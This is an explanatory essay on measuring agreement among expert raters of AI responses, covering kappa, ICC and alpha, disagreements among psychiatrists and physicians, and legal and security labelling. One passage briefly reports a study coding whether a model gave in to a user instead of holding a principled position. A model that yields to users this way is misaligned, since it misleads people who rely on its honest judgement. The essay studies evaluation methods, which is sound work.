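This formula measures absolute agreement. A second version leaves out rater variance to measure consistency. If one psychiatrist always scores one point below another, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is not. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) calculated both for language models that scored other models' replies. On empathy and helpfulness, consistency ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, and absolute agreement from 0.29 to 0.74. The judges mostly agreed on which models were better but used the scale differently.

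Consistency may be enough if a developer only wants to rank responses. A rule such as "block anything that scores below 3" needs absolute agreement, because a strict rater and a lenient one would block different responses.

The ICC also depends on how much the items vary. If the responses are nearly identical, item variance is close to zero, and even tiny differences between raters lower the ICC. Alpha behaves the same way. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far models had come in recognising a user's delusion. Alpha was slightly negative for four models whose scores hardly moved from the lowest stage, even though these were among the models the raters agreed on most.

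Conversely, mixing good and bad work in one dataset can raise the ICC. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior specialists scored reports by doctors and AI models without knowing who had written them. For instructions on how to take the medicine, the ICC was 0.643 for the doctors' reports and 0.645 for the AI reports, but 0.748 for all the reports together. The specialists had not become more consistent, but several AI models scored more than a point higher than the doctors on these instructions, which increased the variance between items.

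### One rater or an average?

Those three values describe the average of five specialists, which is much more reliable than one specialist's score. Averaging leaves the real differences between responses intact while random errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of an average of k raters when one rater has reliability r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Jafari and colleagues found a single-rater ICC of 0.269 among three psychiatrists who rated AI responses. For the average of all three, the formula gives 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525, which matches the value they report. Solving for k shows how many raters a target requires:

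k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Raising reliability from 0.269 to 0.80 takes 11 psychiatrists per response (10.9 before rounding), which few developers would pay for. Even 11 are enough only if their errors are independent. Eight new raters who trained at the same hospital as the first three, and picked up the same habits, would add less than the formula predicts. An error that every rater shares shows up in the ICC as a real difference between responses.

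The formula also works in reverse:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

When Xie and colleagues pooled the doctors' and AI reports, the ICC for the average of five specialists' scores ranged from 0.748 for the medicine instructions to 0.940 for Western diagnosis. These values imply ICCs of about 0.37 and 0.76 for one specialist's scores. Xie and colleagues call their expert scores highly reliable, which is fair for most of the averages they used to compare doctors with models but would mislead a developer who hired one of these specialists to label each response alone.

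The relevant ICC is the one that matches how the developer will use the ratings. If three experts score each item and the training data contains their average, the averaged ICC applies. Many projects use a panel only to measure reliability and then give each remaining item to one expert, as *CRADLE Bench* did after its first three rounds. The single-rater ICC applies to those labels, even if the averaged ICC is higher.

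Comparing one rater with a panel's consensus can mislead in a similar way. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709, well above the 0.612 for pairs of individual physicians, because a majority is less erratic than a single colleague. The best AI grader reached 0.694 against the full panel. The fair comparison is with 0.709, which puts the grader slightly behind the physicians, while a comparison with 0.612 would make it seem better than them.

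### What counts as good agreement?

Researchers often translate these numbers into words. The most popular scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch, who called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary. Cicchetti's guidelines for the ICC call values below 0.40 "poor" and values of 0.75 or higher "excellent". Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below about 0.67.

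These conventions can contradict one another. For the same ratings, the German physicians' kappa of 0.612 is "substantial" according to Landis and Koch, but their alpha of 0.598 is below Krippendorff's minimum. Vach and Gerke object to applying Landis and Koch's labels for kappa to AC1, which is nearly always higher. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of psychiatric interviews that Gwet co-wrote, applies them this way.

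*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes that a measure should count towards deploying an AI system only if its graders reach a kappa of 0.6. Otherwise the company revises the rubric and grades again. Fixing the cut-off in advance is sensible because it stops a team from lowering it after seeing the results. But the two doctors with 5% error rates would pass this test on a balanced sample and fail it where harm is rare, and a new rubric might not help.

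A kappa value is more informative when converted into an error rate. If safe and unsafe responses are equally common, and each rater independently mislabels a share e of them, then κ = (1 − 2e)². A kappa of 0.8 corresponds to an error rate of about 5%, and 0.6 to about 11%. An 11% error rate might be fine for choosing between two writing styles, but it is worrying for labels used to train a classifier to recognise suicidal messages.

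Any kappa compared with a cut-off also needs a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the estimate might change with a different sample. This is especially important for rare harms, because a few responses can change kappa substantially. If the two doctors in the first example had flagged two of the 100 responses in common, rather than none, their kappa would have been 0.37 instead of −0.05. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by adding more unsafe responses to the test, but kappa then measures agreement on the altered mix of responses rather than on everyday work.

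The intervals in published studies are often wide. For Gemma 3 4B, the physicians' kappa of 0.618 has a 95% interval from 0.514 to 0.711, so the true value could plausibly be above or below a 0.6 cut-off. The kappa was higher for the larger Gemma model, but that difference could also be due to chance. Philipp and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling the questions while keeping the same ten physicians, so the intervals show how much kappa might vary with other questions but not with other physicians. A developer who plans to hire new raters needs to know about both.

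### How the task changes the result

The same experts can agree much more on one kind of judgment than on another. The German physicians had an average alpha of 0.598 on whether answers were correct, but only 0.208 on whether the questions were easy, medium or hard. They had a reference answer to guide them on correctness but judged difficulty by personal impression.

The highest agreement comes from narrow, factual criteria. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, describe a Google DeepMind benchmark in which AI agents produce documents such as engineering reports and financial spreadsheets. For 50 tasks, three experts per document marked each criterion as pass or fail, without knowing which model had produced it. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of criteria (interval 99.6% to 100%). They would have agreed on 57.6% by chance, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.996.

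Singh and colleagues report that the three experts graded independently and wrote a reason for each verdict. They do not describe how they kept the experts apart, which matters because agreement this high could also arise if the experts saw each other's marks. If the experts' slips were random, 99.8% agreement would imply that each slipped only about once per thousand verdicts, which is exceptionally careful work. The researchers expected near-unanimity because the criteria specify computed values, tolerances and required fields. They studied only the more heavily weighted criteria, so the result may not apply to minor points of formatting. They also removed some redundant criteria that the documents passed, which probably made agreement harder because those criteria were easy to grade.

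MKA uses the same measure of pairwise agreement as GDPval, where experts reached only 70.8%. GDPval's experts had to decide how much accuracy, structure and style should count, whereas in MKA whoever wrote the rubric had already made most of those decisions. Some of the disagreement therefore arises when the rubric is written, and agreement statistics for the graders don't measure it.

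## Why do qualified clinicians disagree about AI responses?

A low kappa or ICC shows that raters disagree, but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. A psychiatrist who makes careless mistakes may need fewer ratings per day. If two careful psychiatrists have different ideas of good care, the developer needs to decide which idea the model should follow.

Two 2026 studies of why clinicians disagree seem to contradict each other. In one, three psychiatrists differed from each other in consistent ways. In the other, which covered 186 physicians, the average rating barely depended on which physician gave it.

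### Three psychiatrists and three outlooks

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from fictional users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it, then collected 360 responses from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute norming session, where they discussed the scales and practised on examples. Each then rated all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model had written them.

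They scored eight factors from 1 to 5: the severity of potential harm, its likelihood, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, actionability (practical next steps and encouragement) and boundaries (whether the response was clear about a chatbot's limits and recommended professional help when needed). The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, so reliability was "poor" on all eight factors under Cicchetti's guidelines.

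The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other risks. Their scores differed from their shared average by a mean of 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The abstract ranks suicide and self-harm above every other category, but the paper reports a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The 0.137-point gap between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale, though it is unlikely to be chance. The pattern is clearer in the extreme cases, as the six responses that divided the psychiatrists most all concerned suicide or self-harm.

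The psychiatrists differed most on boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 and averaged 2.13, while psychiatrist A averaged 3.82. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one rater scored high, others scored low. A simpler explanation is that some raters scored consistently higher than others. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, alpha is about −1, even though neither rater's scores depend on the responses.

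Interviews after the rating suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and usually passed it if it could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and so considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

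Jafari and colleagues see this disagreement as a conflict of values that a better rubric could not remove, but their rubric probably contributed to it. A score of 2 describes a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. No score fits a response that recommends a professional, doesn't overstep and has no disclaimer. Psychiatrist C could reasonably give it a 2 for the missing disclaimer, and psychiatrist A could give it a 4 for the recommendation, even if they agreed about how chatbots should behave.

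### Which way do the harm scales run?

The paper also contradicts itself about which direction its two harm scales run. In the rubric, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means no foreseeable harm, but in the discussion of the results, higher scores mean more harm. Psychiatrist C gave the highest scores on both scales (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood). The paper concludes that this psychiatrist saw the responses as the most harmful as well as the least helpful, but under the rubric, the scores mean that psychiatrist C saw them as the safest.

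The rubric's version, in which higher scores mean less harm, is far more plausible. The three psychiatrists saw its descriptions beside every response, and each one's ratings averaged at least 3.9 on both harm scales. If high scores meant more harm, they would have judged the typical response from four leading chatbots extremely dangerous.

Psychiatrist C was therefore the strictest of the three on empathy and boundaries but the most lenient on harm, while psychiatrist B saw the most potential harm. The disagreement is just as large, but it does not fit the paper's account of one psychiatrist who was stricter on every measure. A developer who adjusted all of psychiatrist C's scores for strictness would make the harm scores less accurate.

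Three raters are also too few to show how common such differences are. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and orientations, but only one for each outlook, so they could not tell whether differences in ratings came from the outlook or the individual. They present the study as proof that experts *can* disagree this much, and call for others to repeat it with more panels.

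### What 186 physicians disagreed about

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes/no marks from HealthBench, where physicians had disagreed on 22.5% of cases. A case is one response judged against one criterion. Differences in physicians' general strictness explained 2.4% of the variance in the marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%. Removing the marks of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

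The 81.8% residual includes real differences between responses as well as disagreement between clinicians, because the analysis has no separate term for the case. If one response clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, that difference goes into the residual.

The published figures give a rough estimate of how much of the 81.8% is disagreement. When marks are 1 or 0, the variance between physicians judging the same case is half the probability that two of them disagree. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, so this variance is about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves roughly 59 percentage points for disagreement and 23 for real differences between cases.

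The physicians therefore disagreed a lot, but differences in how strict they were overall explained very little of the disagreement. Two physicians who pass the same share of responses can still disagree about a particular one.

Missing information made such splits more likely. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of HealthBench's prompts according to the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases:

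| Uncertainty in the prompt | Share of cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only in the medicine itself | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

If a user asks for a safe dose of a painkiller without mentioning their age or kidney disease, one physician may assume a healthy adult and another may not. But when the evidence does not show which of two treatments is better, both physicians can agree that the response should include that uncertainty. That may be why medical uncertainty had no visible effect on disagreement, although the confidence interval (0.82 to 1.25) is also consistent with a modest effect.

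These labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison was also between different prompts, which may differ in other ways, so it does not prove that adding context to a prompt would make physicians agree more.

### Why the two studies differ

The rating format probably explains much of the contrast. On a five-point scale for empathy, each psychiatrist has to decide what counts as a 3 and can apply that standard to every response. A yes/no question about a specific behaviour leaves less room for this. Jafari and colleagues also found that ratings of severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, which suggests that the psychiatrists were partly scoring an overall impression of danger.

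The number of raters also matters, because one unusual psychiatrist can dominate the result in a panel of three, while one unusual physician among 186 barely affects it. The 2.4% also reflects only differences in overall strictness, so a physician who is strict about emergencies and lenient about tone could look average. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed physicians to differ criterion by criterion, the variance attributed to the criteria alone fell by half, so physicians probably did have consistent differences that are not included in the 2.4%.

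A third study suggests that a small panel of clinicians can reach higher agreement, even on the subject of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, many with users at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on a form with 30 specific items. Alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 across all factors for the three psychiatrists.

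The form probably helped, but it wasn't the only difference. All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, and may have shared its approach to care. They also received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations.

In 27.5% of the clinicians' disagreements, one chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". Under the scoring rule, a single harmful behaviour determines the rating for that part of the conversation, so two clinicians who disagree only about whether a reply gave a suitable crisis line can choose ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

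Yes/no questions do not guarantee strong agreement either. For *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots support people in crisis, three raters marked 2,908 criteria as met or not met and were unanimous on 75%. Kappa was 0.640 for all the marks together, but averaged 0.434 when calculated separately for each aspect of the response. The combined figure is higher partly because responses met some kinds of criteria about 90% of the time and others only 5%, and recognising that difference raises the raters' combined kappa. The researchers attribute most of the drop to these lopsided rates, which lower kappa within each aspect, rather than to confusion among the raters.

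OpenAI's clinicians also had a simple choice, which was whether a response about mental health, suicide or emotional reliance was desirable. In October 2025 the company reported that they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI called this fair reliability, but percent agreement doesn't correct for chance. Kappa, which does, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if half the responses were undesirable, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if only a fifth were. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations for this review, so its clinicians would probably agree more often about everyday ones.

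### Five causes and how to test for them

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements over AI responses to causes such as style, refusals and errors that raters noticed or weighed differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the causes among the data, the task and the rater. Sorting them by the test that would detect each one is more useful to a developer who has to fix the problem.

| Cause | Example | Test | Result that would support it |
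|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | A tired physician overlooks a wrong dose | Have the same rater judge the same response again weeks later | The rater's two judgements often differ |
| Missing information | Two psychiatrists imagine users of different ages | Add the missing facts | Raters move closer together |
| Unclear instructions | No score on the scale fits the response | Rewrite the rubric | Agreement rises on new responses |
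| Different thresholds | Both raters see a small risk, but only one calls it unsafe | Compare which responses each rater flags | The strict rater flags everything the lenient rater flags, and more |
| Different values | One rater puts safety first and another puts engagement first | Interview the raters, then predict their next ratings | The predictions are correct |

Slips can make clinicians disagree even when they share the same standards. Two raters with the same standards and the same rate of slips should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier ratings. If they agree with each other less than that, something besides slips is contributing to the disagreement. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers twice rated chatbots' advice on nerve pain in the lower back. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.70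 to 1.0 between each reviewer's first and second ratings, and from 0.54 to 0.85 between the two reviewers. For five of the six chatbots, both reviewers were more consistent with themselves than with each other. The study used only nine clinical questions, so each of these figures is very uncertain.

People can be much less consistent when the question is a matter of taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten lay participants repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. When their first preference was only slight, this fell to 58.6%, not far above chance.

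Experts' own scores also change over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked technical experts to rescore AI-written business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, although none moved by more than one point. The sample may have been tiny, since every percentage they report is a multiple of 12.5%.

Neither of the two main studies had clinicians rate anything twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement came from random mistakes. Such mistakes alone cannot explain the psychiatrists' results, because they would not make one psychiatrist's ratings consistently higher than another's. They could explain much of the disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

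Clinicians may disagree because they are missing information about the user. As Psychiatrist B said in the interview, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A developer could test for this by giving raters the same response with and without a short description of the user. If the ratings will train a model, raters should not penalise it for failing to know details such as the user's age, because it didn't have the description when it answered. They could still judge whether it should have asked.

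Raters can disagree because their instructions are unclear. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), coders judged whether a model that changed its position had a principled reason or had given in to the user. The researchers then tightened the rubric by requiring coders to quote the passage that showed a principled reason, count ambiguous cases as giving in, and use a new category for borderline cases. Agreement (kappa) on this question rose from 0.52 to 0.74, and on two other questions from 0.68 to 0.81 and from 0.71 to 0.78.

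An increase like this does not prove that the labels became more accurate, because a rule that tells coders what to choose when unsure will raise agreement even if the rule is wrong. Better criteria may not help much in HealthBench, where the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. The boundaries scale is more promising. A developer could replace it with two yes/no questions, one about the disclaimer and one about recommending professional help, and see whether psychiatrists still disagree.

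Clinicians can disagree because they use different thresholds for calling a response unsafe. Suppose a strict physician flags 30 of 100 responses as unsafe and a lenient one flags 10. If the strict physician also flagged all 10 of those, the two probably rank the responses similarly but use different thresholds, and the developer can set a common one for them. If they share only three flags, the number expected by chance, a common threshold will not help.

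*Human vs. artificial intelligence* shows that raters can agree on which response is better and still disagree about whether a response contains errors. Three evaluators (one beginner, one advanced and one expert) compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines. They nearly always preferred the physician's answer, and their agreement on this preference was high (alpha = 0.943). Their agreement on whether an answer contained a factual error was much lower (alpha = 0.486). The expert found errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers and 12 of the physicians', while the advanced evaluator found them in 23 of ChatGPT's and 5 of the physicians'.

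When an expert flags an error that other evaluators don't, the expert may have a lower threshold for calling something an error, or may know more. Asking evaluators to name each error can separate these explanations, which comparing flags alone can't do. If the others accept the error once they see it, the expert knew more.

Low agreement alone is weak evidence that clinicians hold different values. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts judged whether models had chosen suitable principles from cognitive behavioural therapy. Agreement between their preferences, measured by kappa, stayed near zero and never exceeded 0.123. The experts might belong to rival schools of therapy, but they might also have found several options equally good and picked one almost at random.

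Interviews can help, but people do not always describe their own judgement accurately. Lin and colleagues asked nine experts to explain their scoring criteria, then added these explanations to the information a small language model used to predict their scores. The predictions became worse for seven of the nine experts and better for one. The way the researchers added the explanations may be part of the reason. The experts also wrote their explanations after scoring, so they may have been justifying earlier decisions.

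This is why the interview should lead to a prediction. Psychiatrist C's stated rule is easy to check because it implies that responses reminding users they are talking to an AI should score higher on boundaries. If new ratings follow the rule, it is probably a standard the psychiatrist really uses. Otherwise, the developer should look for another explanation before redesigning its training around a clinical philosophy.

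### Should developers average different values or preserve them?

Researchers mostly agree about how to handle disagreement caused by slips and unclear instructions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this disagreement "noise" and says developers should remove it. It says they should instead record and study disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experience. Researchers dispute how to use this second kind in training.

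Jafari and colleagues argue against averaging psychiatrists' conflicting scores. If psychiatrist A gives a response 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3, which on their scale means a partial disclaimer, though neither psychiatrist thinks the response has one. Averaging can also hide a warning. If two psychiatrists give a response 5 for severity of harm and the third gives it 1, the average is 3.67, even though the third thinks the response could lead to a death.

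They recommend that experts declare their clinical outlook before they start rating, and that developers keep each rating linked to that outlook. A crisis line could then give more weight to ratings from psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. Strong disagreement would trigger human review or more cautious behaviour from the model. They doubt that adjudication would settle such cases, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible position. Longer norming sessions might produce conformity instead of better judgement.

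Some datasets already preserve disagreement. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) describes a set of questions about everyday psychiatric work, written by practising US clinicians and designed to represent differing expert opinions on ambiguous tasks.

One argument for averaging clinicians' ratings is that a chatbot has to send the user one reply, so somebody must eventually combine the views or choose between them. Averaging also reduces random error. Some disagreements come from mistakes rather than different perspectives, as when a physician overlooks an overdose, and a dataset that keeps every rating includes those mistakes.

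Experimental evidence gives some support to averaging. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping all the ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, and averaging them lowered it by 0.229. Keeping all the ratings was about 53% more effective than a majority vote, and nearly six times as effective as using only items on which everyone agreed. The main loss came from discarding minority views, which averaging partly preserves. But toxicity is very different from suicide risk, and a lower average score cannot show whether the model's behaviour would make sense to any one clinician.

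A model may not learn every view that a dataset preserves. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models that predict how individual raters will judge a text worked less well for raters who often disagreed with others. Having more ratings from a person did not significantly improve the predictions. A psychiatrist's unusual but sound view could therefore remain in the dataset and still have little influence on the model.

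Developers should at least store the individual ratings, since they can calculate an average later but cannot recover the ratings from it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends recording which raters disagree, on which items and how sure they were, before deciding what the system should do about the disagreement. If repeat ratings show that the disagreement mostly comes from slips, averaging is the right choice.

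If clinicians disagree about values, it is usually better for the developer to make the decision openly and write it into the rubric. For example, a developer can consult psychiatrists, patients and crisis workers before setting a policy on whether a chatbot must remind a suicidal user that it is not a professional. Raters can then judge whether a response follows the policy, even if they would have chosen a different one. Some experts will still think the policy is wrong, and their objections should go to the people who set it rather than be averaged into the scores.

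## What is different about rating legal and cybersecurity work?

Lawyers and security specialists can often check a model's answer against something besides their own judgement, whereas clinicians who disagree about a chatbot's tone usually have little else to consult. A lawyer can look up a case the model cites, and a security specialist can run an attack it describes. But no database or test can settle questions such as how strong an argument is or how urgently a company should fix a flaw. Raters tend to agree well when they share something to check against, and much less well otherwise.

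### Legal answers depend on place and date

The correct answer to a legal question can differ between states and change over time, whereas an overdose is equally dangerous in every state. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with 202 questions, 70 of which concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law. One was whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, the region of one US federal appeals court, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Another region's appeals court may interpret the same statute differently.

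The researchers rated whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether its sources supported it. Confirming that a cited case exists is not enough. One tool, Lexis+ AI, described the rule from the case *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, a real decision that had overturned it. A rater has to find the source, read it to see whether it supports the claim, and check whether a later decision or statute has replaced it.

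Anyone with access to a legal database can find the source, but the other steps often need legal training. For example, Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which an American lawyer would know at once is impossible.

Three raters graded the answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated (false, or citing a source that did not support the claim). A fourth rater, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them, for a kappa of 0.77. With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 73% to 93%. The instructions also removed some difficult choices, for example by counting partly correct answers as correct.

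Raters may not need to be specialists if they have a good reference answer. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers judged a model's answers to questions about statutes, using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They reached a kappa of 0.88 and considered specialised legal expertise unnecessary for the task, although someone with that expertise had to write the official answers.

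### When lawyers have little to check against

Agreement was much lower in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), where two annotators trained in French civil law decided whether passages from court decisions applied particular legal articles without citing them. They agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 passage-article pairs, with a kappa of 0.33. They could read both texts, but neither recorded whether the judge had relied on the article. The paper compares the disputed cases to what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "penumbra" of a legal concept, where its application is uncertain.

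Lawyers can also disagree about which documents matter to a case. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) studied documents that Verizon had collected for a US Justice Department investigation of its purchase of MCI, another telephone company. Verizon had used 225 attorneys to decide which documents the department's request covered. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers judged a random sample of 5,000 documents again, without seeing the original decisions.

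The original attorneys had marked 9.8% of this sample as relevant, compared with 24.2% for team A and 28.8% for team B. The published counts give these results:

| Comparison | Percent agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Agreement on "relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review and team A | 75.6% | 70.8% | 0.16 | 28% |
| Original review and team B | 72.0% | 67.1% | 0.15 | 27% |
| Team A and team B | 70.3% | 61.0% | 0.24 | 44% |

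A senior Verizon litigator who co-wrote the paper made the final decision on the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed, and marked only about 375 as relevant. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably about how broadly to read the request. Lawyers legitimately read requests more broadly or narrowly depending on the opponent and the risks of handing over too little, and a reviewer who doesn't know the strategy has to guess. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the original review ran for 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months.

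Experts can disagree even when they have the rule in front of them and have been trained on it. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six lawyers, law graduates and law students attended a training session on the EU's AI Act, then judged whether descriptions of AI systems complied with it. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, just below the minimum Krippendorff recommended.

Agreement in published legal datasets looks higher than this on average. *I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) examined 29 publications and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677 among those that reported each measure. These averages probably overstate agreement across the field, because many legal studies use only one annotator or don't report agreement, according to *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), which cites the same survey.

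### Splitting a legal memo into parts

For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) interviewed four lawyers about how they review an answer. The lawyers typically split it into separate assertions, checked whether each was true, then considered whether it was relevant and what was missing. When the researchers built a review tool around this process, lawyers agreed more about correctness, but their agreement about relevance remained low. Raters who split answers this way therefore still need judgement, particularly about relevance.

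A case in *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work. The benchmark has models interview simulated clients and write legal memos, based on 461 cases from Chinese and US courts. In this case, a Chinese worker injured in July 2009 accepted a settlement of 4,000 yuan on the day of leaving hospital. The employer had applied for official recognition of the injury one day earlier, without the worker's knowledge. A later assessment found a lasting disability, for which the legal benefits were far higher than the settlement.

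One model's memo gave the settlement as 40,000 yuan, suggested that the employer might have failed to report the injury, and treated the agreement as possibly invalid. A developer could split the rating into four questions:

| Question for the rater | What the rater can check | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the settlement amount right? | The signed agreement | Any careful reader |
| Did the employer report the injury? | The dated application | Any careful reader |
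| Can a court cancel an unfair agreement, and is there still time to ask? | The law in force on the relevant date | A lawyer who knows Chinese contract law |
| Is invalidity the worker's strongest argument? | Similar cases, which may point both ways | A lawyer who handles Chinese employment disputes |

The date matters because China replaced its contract statute with a Civil Code in 2021. A rater who applied today's rules to a 2009 agreement without checking could mark a correct memo wrong.

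Even the judges disagreed about the last question. The first court treated the agreement as voluntary, but the appeal court cancelled it as grossly unfair. It rejected the argument that the agreement was invalid. A lawyer who rated the memo before the appeal could reasonably have preferred a different argument from the one the appeal court accepted.

DLawBench uses the court's reasoning as its reference, so raters only have to decide whether a memo covers the required points. Ten legal experts checked 422 criteria, with three experts assigned to each consultation. Average pairwise kappa was 0.753 on the legal issues and 0.792 on whether the model had asked the client the right questions. This agreement is good, but it measures how consistently experts judge whether a memo matches an expert's list. A memo that argued well for the losing side would score badly, and the required points might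 have been different if the appeal had failed.

### Security claims that a test can settle

If a model's response describes a flaw in a program and includes an attack meant to exploit it, a cybersecurity rater can sometimes check the claim by running the attack on an isolated machine. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists. A failed one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the attack may contain a small mistake or the test machine may have different settings. It is even harder to check a claim that code is safe. A mathematical proof can rule out particular kinds of error, but ten failed attacks don't show that another would fail.

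Many security labels do not come from tests like these. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft and colleagues (2023) checked four collections of code that researchers use to train programs to find flaws. They took 70 random functions (short units of code) labeled "vulnerable" from each. Two researchers with two to five years of security experience read each function and its history separately, reaching a kappa of 0.627, then discussed their disagreements.

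| Dataset | Where the labels came from | "Vulnerable" labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Programs written to contain known flaws | 100% |
| Devign | Developers' fixes, filtered by hand | 80% |
| Big-Vul | Code changed in published security fixes | 54.3% |
| D2A | Warnings from an automatic tool | 28.6% |

Most errors in Big-Vul and Devign arose because a security fix often changes harmless code too, or because the datasets' creators mistook an ordinary change for a security fix. *R+R* (2025) later found similar problems in a dataset for automatic repair, including correct code labelled as faulty and flaws labelled as the wrong type.

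The percentages for real software also depend on judgement. The two researchers decided whether the code was relevant to the reported flaw without trying to attack the code, and they counted the label as correct when they were unsure. They did not check the "not vulnerable" labels because they had no reliable way to confirm them.

If a developer takes screening questions from such a dataset, candidates can lose marks for correct answers. A candidate who agreed perfectly with the two researchers would score only about 54% on functions that Big-Vul labels vulnerable. Questions based on code with deliberately planted flaws have more reliable answers, though that code may be simpler than what raters will see at work.

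### Severity is harder to agree on

After confirming that a flaw exists, a rater judges how serious it is. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for this. The rater answers eight questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are "High" and those of 9.0 or more are "Critical".

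Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four security problems each. One was a web page on which an attacker had stored a malicious script that ran in every visitor's browser. The raters had to say whether an attack needed any action by the victim, and 58% said it did. In the official examples, the answer is also yes, because the victim has to visit the page. Running the attack would not have settled the disagreement, because raters could agree about what happens and still disagree about whether opening a page counts as an action.

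Raters agreed less on the "Scope" question, which asks whether an attack can affect anything beyond the component that contains the flaw. They split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws examined on this question, and agreement was close to chance. CVSS dropped Scope as a separate question in version 4.0, released in November 2023, so some of this disagreement may have disappeared.

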